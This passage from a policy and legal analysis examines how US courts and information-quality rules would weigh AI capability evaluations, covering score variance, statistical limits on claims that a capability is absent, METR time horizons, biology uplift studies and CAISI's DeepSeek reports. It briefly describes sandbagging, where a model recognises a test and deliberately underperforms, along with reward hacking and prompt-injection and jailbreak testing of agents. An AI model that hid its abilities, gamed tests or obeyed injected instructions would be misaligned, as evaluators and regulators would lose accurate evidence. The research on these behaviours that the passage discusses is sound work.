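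A court reviewing a restriction on an AI model would start with the statute that authorizes it. The table shows which features of the evidence would then help or hurt the government's case.

| Ruling | Would help | Would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (1976) | Several different tests that point the same way, even if none is conclusive | A suspicion with no test results behind it |
| Benzene (1980) | An estimate of how likely serious harm is with the current safeguards | A presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise |
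| Formaldehyde (1983) | Tests under conditions typical of the networks or users in question | Reliance on one benchmark; a failure rate based only on jailbreaks chosen because they worked; "up to" estimates |
| Nuclear waste (1983) | Forecasts of future capabilities that disclose the uncertainty | Errors on simple facts, such as which version the evaluators tested |
| *Loper Bright* (2024) | Technical findings, such as a model's score | The agency's own reading of a legal term, unless Congress let the agency define it |
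| *Wages and White Lion* (2025) | Guidance that leaves room for different kinds of tests | A new pass mark with no explanation, when developers had relied on the old one |
| *Seven County* (2025) | Reasonable, well-explained choices about which risks to study | Unexplained gaps in the analysis |

The Kimi K3 assessment would avoid one of the CPSC's mistakes, because UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion to small, poorly defended networks. The assessment's cyber range had no defenders, so it did not represent an average company network, just as the complaint homes did not represent an average home. An agency that used the same result to predict attacks on companies in general would be much easier to challenge.

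The laboratory trial with novices could contribute to a case like the one against lead, where judges considered many inconclusive studies together. Under the formaldehyde ruling, the trial alone would be weak support for a ban, because its estimate of AI's effect ranged from reducing novices' success to more than doubling it.

The harm from a wrong decision also differs between models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so wrongly allowing its release is more harmful. A restriction on a hosted model is easier to reverse, but in the meantime it could deny security teams a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. An agency that had weighed both harms could better defend itself against a claim that it acted arbitrarily.

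## How repeatable and conclusive AI evaluations are

A developer that wants to overturn a restriction will look for three separate weaknesses in the test behind it. The same team may get a different result when it reruns the test, another team may be unable to get the result independently, or the result may be a poor guide to harm outside the test. For example, an automated exam can give nearly the same score every time and still poorly predict whether someone could make a pathogen. The IQA's phrase "capable of being substantially reproduced" covers none of these weaknesses fully, because it mainly concerns repeating the analysis of existing data.

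### Why scores vary

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and evaluators sometimes set it to zero in the hope of getting identical answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They gave three models 500 programming tasks, using two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it) and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests differ between runs.

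A difference of a few points matters if an agency is comparing two similar models or if a score is close to the threshold, but not if a model is far above it. Results on single tasks vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, describes a task on which one agent scored 0 of 28 points in one run and 19 in another.

The number of attempts also changes the score. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed would care about the 52.9%, while one with only one chance would care about the 34.4%. An official who quotes a score should therefore say how many attempts the agent had.

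Tools can affect a score far more than chance does. Devstral-2, an open-weight model, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, so two honest teams could publish scores almost 30 points apart for the same model. In the cyber test that Barnett and Thiergart describe, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% in a single attempt, and to 100% with several. Temperature settings can also change the result. Another model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so an evaluator who chose zero to make the test look more repeatable would have understated what the model could do.

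Some tests contain faulty tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that about 5% of the 1,507 old software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark had descriptions too vague to work from. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, and its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the way the test demands. A score of 60% on ExploitGym would therefore be close to the highest possible, but a reader couldn't tell that from the raw score alone.

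Graders make mistakes in the model's favour too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff and software look for reward hacks, in which a model scores by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In March 2026 METR corrected some of its published figures after finding an error in its statistics.

If test questions leak, a score may reflect memory instead of skill. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices answering biology questions, a few participants found the full text of questions from two of the eight benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of these benchmarks and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Keeping questions private prevents such leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

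A rerun also needs the same model. Developers can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. An open-weight model is easier to check because anyone can keep a copy. Models can also change during a study. Hong and colleagues gave participants in their laboratory trial two new models partway through, as the companies released them.

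Finally, a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model could imitate a weaker one perfectly if it notices every difference its evaluator notices. Pushing the model harder would not expose it, though a more perceptive evaluator might. A developer that relies only on test behaviour to show that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model did not sandbag.

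### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a grader correctly finds that a model broke into a test network, the model can break into that network. Later failures may show that it rarely succeeds, but they don't show that it can't. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from poor tools, too few attempts, bad luck or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A developer contesting a positive finding will therefore gain little by showing that the model failed a repeat test. It would do better to show that the grader was wrong or that the test conditions were unlike real ones.

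Failures can still put a limit on how often a model succeeds under the conditions tested. Suppose a model fails in all 60 of 60 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a model fails every one of about 60 trials, evaluators can rule out a success rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but the model could still succeed once in every 25 attempts. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate at that confidence level.

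A small number of successes also gives an imprecise estimate of the true success rate. With 3 successes in 20 trials, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, as would three or fewer if it were at the top.

The table applies the same arithmetic to real results. For rows with no successes, it gives the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

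| Result | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 0 of 60 | up to 5% |
| 0 of 300 | up to 1% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 completing The Last Ones) | 0.3–45% |
| 3 of 20 | 3–38% |
| 245 of 250 (Mythos 5.1's Firefox exploits) | 95–99% |

A low success rate can still be dangerous. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

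These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. According to METR, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If evaluators ran 20 tasks three times each, and each task gave the same result every time, 60 failures would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 14% rather than 5%.

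In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. Officials first choose the highest success rate they would tolerate. Evaluators may then report that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely for a model at or above that rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

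Power, the chance of detecting something that is true, also matters to developers. With a threshold of 5% and 60 trials, evaluators can clear a model only if it never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well under the threshold, would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once and so not being cleared. The paper describes a way to check results as they come in and stop once they are conclusive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

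The paper also corrects for testing many capabilities at once, since some models would otherwise pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and the same 5% threshold, evaluators would need to see a model fail 104 times in a row on each.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm is common. Suppose officials want to know whether a model gives dangerous answers to 1% of prompts or to half that. If it gives none in 520 prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of almost 14. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only 23%, which is hardly any evidence. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is again half that, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve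 the odds.

Kaur also explains why an attack's high success rate can be uninformative. If an attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure on a particular model cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it works on 90% of both, its failure doesn't change those odds. By the same logic, a jailbreak that works equally well on every company's models is a poor reason to single out one company.

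*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". This limitation matters more to a developer that must show its model is safe under a safety-case rule than to an agency defending a restriction, because the agency can rely on tests that did find the capability.

### METR's time horizons

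METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete show how uncertain even a carefully documented measurement can be. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six runs at each task and fits a curve:

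P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

In this equation, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

METR (2026) warned in January that its time horizon measure is not precise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An agency that reported "about five hours" without the interval would be accurate but misleading. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster, so it does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours.

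Longer time horizons are harder to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long those would take humans. When a model solves almost every task in a test, the results reveal little about where its limit is. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

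METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported in November that models were rapidly improving at AI research and development but that their abilities were "getting harder to measure". One reason is that some important research skills can't be graded against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Human judgement can capture skills that automatic grading misses, but another team's judges may disagree, so such results are easier to dispute.

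Outsiders can check METR's time horizons because it publishes its code and raw data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including uncertainty from failed attempts. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

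*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The claim that models are improving quickly is therefore better supported than the claim that a particular model has a particular horizon. But a legal restriction on a model normally requires a claim about that specific model. If a law set its threshold at, say, 40 hours, officials would be relying on the measurement in the range where it is least precise.

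How well the horizons predict performance at work is also uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the estimates from a broader index of AI capabilities. But they suggest that benchmarks overstate performance, which is consistent with METR's own finding that scores drop substantially when evaluators judge the whole result instead of using automatic checks.

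Giving evaluators more access to a company can produce better evidence, but fewer people can check it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential material on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot test the conclusions without the redacted evidence.

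### What outsiders could check about Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because, it said, the model was a leap forward in finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. Most outsiders could not test it. In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

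Some critics argued that the two models were about equally good. This was true of an early version of Mythos Preview that some evaluators had tested, but the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models. The two sides could therefore disagree without either having made a mistake, so a legal finding should identify the exact model version and the test used.

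The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because no suitable benchmark was hard enough. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a better model.

Curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, was a harder test. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the flaws that Mythos and two other models flagged at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms. The rate fell as the company taught the models about its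 own systems.

Epoch also had to rely on other people's scores. It read some of them off published charts and could not confirm how the security company XBOW had run its benchmark. Most scores were for single attempts, but others were for 8, 12 or 16.

The index could not include one result because UK AISI had not published an average score for it. The April version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model completed it in none. The difference between Mythos and any one of those models is not statistically significant, since two equally capable models with three successes between them would split them this way, with all three going to Mythos, about 10% of the time. The result is more convincing because several other models each failed all ten attempts. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that UK AISI still could not say whether Mythos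 could attack well-defended systems.

A government statement that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits would therefore be hard to challenge. But if an agency said that only Mythos could find the flaws in question, the developer could cite the curl result and the extra spending in response.

### The laboratory trial of biological uplift

Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial is the largest public randomised test of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or had ten participants or fewer. The 2025 trial's participants, 81% of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

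The trial's design addressed many objections that lawyers would raise. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and an independent statistician randomly assigned people to the two groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. However, after the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing a harmless virus to a fifth of its original level. A critic might compare this with the EPA's change of confidence interval, but the researchers made the change before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have used it to favour either one. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. Both funders had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the design, but neither had authority over it.

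The trial's weakness was its small size. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did, or nine people in total. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. At these low rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The EPA had the same problem with small studies of secondhand smoke, so it pooled them.

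Both sides of a dispute over regulation could quote the trial accurately.

| Finding | Who might cite it | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people finished the core tasks with AI | A developer opposing a restriction | Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily miss a real benefit |
| The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps | An agency defending a restriction | The exception was completing the DNA assembly task, and starting more steps is not the same as finishing |
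| Among regular attenders, 79.7% grew cells successfully with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025) | An agency | This was one of many comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can unbalance the groups |
| The pooled analysis makes more than a 2.6-fold benefit on a typical task unlikely | A developer | The researchers devised it after the trial, and it covers mid-2025 models used by novices |
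| Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model | A developer | People can misjudge what helped them |

The two sides disagree partly because a developer treats "no significant difference" as a reason to leave the model alone, while an agency treats it as an unanswered question. Officials could narrow the dispute by deciding in advance how large an effect would justify a restriction, then checking whether the trial was big enough to detect it. This trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds. The researchers also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because later models, better tools or more skilled users could change them.

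### Expert virology questions

Exam results look far more alarming. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions. In their own study of 57 novices, using AI raised accuracy roughly fourfold, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which leaves no serious doubt that the models helped. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

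This study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model quality does not explain the difference. Experts wrote the exam questions and described each problem in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work, and people who used the models more did not do measurably better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice had little chance of spotting.

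An exam score is easier to repeat than a laboratory trial, but it is a weaker guide to the harm novices could do. An agency that used the 94% figure to estimate how many amateurs could make a virus would face the same objection the CPSC did when it used heavily exposed rats to estimate the risk in people's homes. The score is more relevant to a trained biologist who can judge the answers and act on them, although neither study tested whether AI helps such a biologist in the laboratory.

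Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. An agency deciding about a new model will usually have a recent exam score but a laboratory trial of models that people no longer use.

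## A CAISI model report tested against the information quality rules

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The report compared DeepSeek unfavourably with its American rivals and warned people about its products, but it did not restrict anyone. The tobacco companies' defeat on appeal suggests that DeepSeek could not have challenged the report directly in court. Its main formal remedy in the United States was to request a correction.

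### What CAISI tested

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

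The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the leading US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the results would not reflect any extra filters on that service.

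Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called the evaluation a political attack disguised as science in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks and had not tested older American models or looked for American bias. He correctly noted that CAISI had found no backdoors or spying, but its announcement had not alleged any. His complaint that CAISI left out other open models is wrong, because it tested gpt-oss, which is open.

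CAISI later published reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, as well as the joint assessment of Kimi K3. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI still published some assessments that summer, but the latest on NIST's list covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model released in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

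### Did NIST disseminate the report?

The IQA applies only to information that an agency disseminates. Under NIST's guidelines, this includes information NIST releases that represents or supports its policies. The DeepSeek evaluation seems to qualify. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, Lutnick presented the findings as his department's work, and NIST emailed a summary to subscribers.

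However, the guidelines exclude press releases and "fundamental research communications", a category that covers much of what NIST's scientists write. NIST has already used the second exclusion to reject a complaint about benchmark figures.

That complaint came from Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design Classic McEliece, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST had considered it as a possible standard and, in March 2025, published a report comparing it with its competitors. Bernstein (2025), in *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, objected that one figure in the report overstated, by a factor of about four, the computing time needed to generate a key. He said NIST had copied the figure from an outside website that had tested an older version of the software, and that the website had carried a notice since at least April 2024 that its numbers were out of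 date.

NIST (2025) denied the request after 89 days, saying the guidelines did not cover the report because it was a research communication. It also defended the figure, saying that it had copied the number accurately, that the website had added the warning after NIST collected the data, and that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions. Bernstein's appeal took more than five months, partly because of a 43-day government shutdown, and NIST rejected it in January 2026.

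NIST's defence of the figure is not convincing. Copying a number accurately does not show that it belongs to the right version of the software. NIST said it was confident the version was right, but its first reply did not mention rerunning the software, which would have settled the question. An AI developer could get the same kind of answer if the wrong version of its model were tested.

NIST would find it harder to call CAISI's evaluations research communications. Bernstein had challenged a numbered research report with 17 named authors. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the news section of NIST's website, under the centre's own name. OMB's 2002 guidelines let government scientists publish research as academics do, but recommend a disclaimer that the agency may not agree. It would be odd to treat a report as the private view of some researchers when a cabinet secretary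 had promoted it. The press-release exclusion would probably protect Lutnick's statement, as it protected the Justice Department's statement about Harkonen, but the evaluation is more than an announcement.

No one appears to have filed a correction request with NIST about an AI evaluation. NIST lists requests only for 2025, and Bernstein's request is the closest precedent.

### Is it influential?

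NIST states in its guidelines that it does not expect to publish influential scientific information, because it does not regulate anyone. NIST (2019) took the same position before CAISI existed. But under OMB's test, information is influential if it is a principal basis for a federal decision, which need not be a regulation. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models that the government may buy. If officials rejected a model mainly because of CAISI's tests, the results would be influential under OMB's test.

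Information can also be influential through its effect on private decisions. Budd wrote that CAISI's DeepSeek findings help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. DeepSeek would therefore need evidence that it had lost customers because of the report. For now, NIST has the better argument on the 2025 report, but its blanket assumption is out of date.

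### Is it objective?

The clearest problem with the presentation is the claim in NIST's announcement that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence is that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. One cheaper model does not justify a claim about American models in general, and NIST could fix this by changing a sentence. A request for that change would be much more likely to succeed than one asking NIST to withdraw the report.

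Hartford also complained that NIST gave no method for the cost comparison. The announcement gives little detail, but the full report describes the benchmarks and explains how CAISI counted tokens, the units of text that models process and developers charge for.

CAISI's claim that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives is harder to assess because someone has to decide which statements are inaccurate. A requester would want to see the questions and the marking rules. In a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) used more questions and gave the kind of context the guidelines require, warning that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

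Hartford's charge of political bias is partly fair, but political motives are a reason to check CAISI's figures, not proof that they are wrong. The government told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so readers see detailed reports on those models' weaknesses, while American models mostly appear as comparisons. However, CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese developer, reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American alternative on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

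### Could an outsider reproduce it?

An outsider could repeat much of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek releases its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run exactly the same model. CAISI disclosed the hardware, the main settings, the token limits and the standard software it used to run the model as an agent. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, to check that it had set the model up properly. The tests of the American models in the comparison are harder to repeat, because most of those models are available only through their developers' services.

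The private tests are the larger obstacle. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is roughly level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind. The difference comes largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public.

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
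|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Limited outside access | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private to CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI also used 285 difficult challenges from a university's cybersecurity platform. V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, but CAISI ran only some of the challenges on V4 Pro and estimated its results on the rest.

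To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of success. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. Giving mathematics more weight than abstract reasoning could produce a smaller gap.

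The IQA's test for reproducibility is whether another analyst could get similar results from the same data. CAISI published the equation and average scores but not the results for each question, so an outsider could not recalculate the 800 from the report alone. CAISI said it would publish a fuller account of the method.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some questions private, including the risk of leaks. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could also teach someone how to make one, and publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail.

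But NIST could release the score for each question without the question itself, and let vetted outsiders examine the rest. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it. If that approach works for AI tests, a developer could check the scoring without getting the questions.

### Peer review and affected persons

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the V4 Pro evaluation mentions outside peer review, which OMB requires only for influential findings. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, a schedule that would make formal review difficult. Without such a review, NIST could not rely on the presumption that its findings are objective, but the requester would still have to prove the error.

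A foreign developer should qualify as an affected person because NIST's definition has no nationality requirement. It covers anyone, including corporations, who "uses, benefits from, or is harmed by" the information. An American company that builds products on DeepSeek's weights could also file a request, which might help if DeepSeek wanted to avoid a public dispute with the US government.

Requesters have reason to act quickly, because NIST can refuse to consider a correction that would "serve no useful purpose". NIST gives the example of information that is valid only for a short, stated period. CAISI's reports have no expiry date, but NIST might argue that nobody needs a correction to a report on a model that DeepSeek has replaced. A developer could reply that people still download the old weights and that CAISI's later reports use the same methods.

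### When a system card is covered

The IQA does not cover a system card on a developer's own website, or a link to it from NIST's website. The IQA does apply if NIST presents the card's findings as its own, or uses them to develop a report or make a decision. NIST's guidelines then require the findings to be of "known quality", and NIST must disclose their limitations and uncertainties.

This rule already matters for CAISI's reports. In its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) used the developer's own results alongside its independent tests. In the V4 Pro report, it quoted DeepSeek's scores mainly to dispute them, not to endorse them. The rule would have more effect if CAISI relied on an American developer's test of dangerous biology without repeating it. CAISI would then need to know how the company ran the test and tell readers what remained uncertain. When Bernstein invoked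 the same rule, NIST mostly replied that it had quoted its source correctly, so NIST may not apply the rule very strictly.

### The stricter demands of Executive Order 14303

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303 in May 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), makes several demands that would affect AI evaluations:

- Agencies must publish the data and analyses behind influential scientific information, along with the models and source code they used, as far as practicable.
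- Officials must document uncertainty and explain how it carries through their calculations.
- They should rely on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise relevant.
- They must weigh all the relevant evidence by its quality, and their public statements must match the results.

"Models" here means the agency's analytical models. For the V4 Pro report, that would include the code that produced the score of 800. It would not necessarily include the private exam questions, because agencies can still withhold material to protect national security or confidential business information. The publication rule also applies only to influential information, so NIST can avoid the most demanding part of the order as long as it maintains that it produces none.

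The rules on uncertainty are broader. NIST already had a policy requiring uncertainty figures with its measurements, and the V4 Pro report follows it, giving the model's score as 800 ± 28. The 2025 announcement gives no margin of error for its ratio of 12 or its 94% jailbreak rate. A requester could reasonably ask NIST to add margins next to those headline figures.

The limit on worst-case assumptions could cause more argument. A developer might call strong elicitation, or a test with safeguards switched off, an overly precautionary scenario. Neither is one if the agency claims only to have measured what the model can do. But if officials used the result to predict real attacks, they would need to say how likely attackers are to have the same tools, access and time.

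**The case for the order.** Trump argued that agencies had damaged public trust by presenting weak or unlikely findings as solid science. He cited, for example, a federal fisheries agency that restricted the lobster industry based on a worst-case forecast for right whales that the agency thought was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the agency's decision. Many scientists also demand of each other the data, code and honest error margins that the order requires. These requirements would have helped with some problems in earlier disputes, such as the EPA's late change of confidence interval and, if the chromium industry had shared its data, that industry's split dataset.

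Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order in 2025, mainly out of concern about political control. Each agency head must choose a senior appointee to run the process for handling alleged violations. That person can have scientific information corrected under the IQA's procedures and refer employees for possible discipline. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process but does not have to. Critics also feared that officials would use demands for reproducibility to discard inconvenient evidence, particularly studies that rely on confidential records or unrepeatable events.

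The DeepSeek report shows why the enforcement arrangement is a problem. Lutnick's claim about foreign AI went well beyond tests of a single developer, so it arguably broke the rule that public statements must match the results. But Lutnick, as head of the Commerce Department, would choose the appointee who handles any complaint about his claim. A CAISI scientist who published a finding that embarrassed the administration would face the same process with much less protection.

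The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025, and agencies had to update their policies to match. NIST's information quality guidelines, updated in July 2026, do not describe a separate complaints process under the order. The head of the division that published the information still decides correction requests, and the associate director for laboratory programmes decides appeals.

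The order gives outsiders no right to sue. It also exempts agency actions related to national security, unless the agency head applies it to them. CAISI described DeepSeek's shortcomings as a possible risk to national security, so Lutnick could argue that the order does not apply to the report.

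## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

CAISI's critical reports did not prevent DeepSeek from offering its models. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. This was the first time the US government had cut off access to an AI model because of its capabilities. The order lasted 18 days, and the government did not publish the evidence for it.

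### From release to reversal

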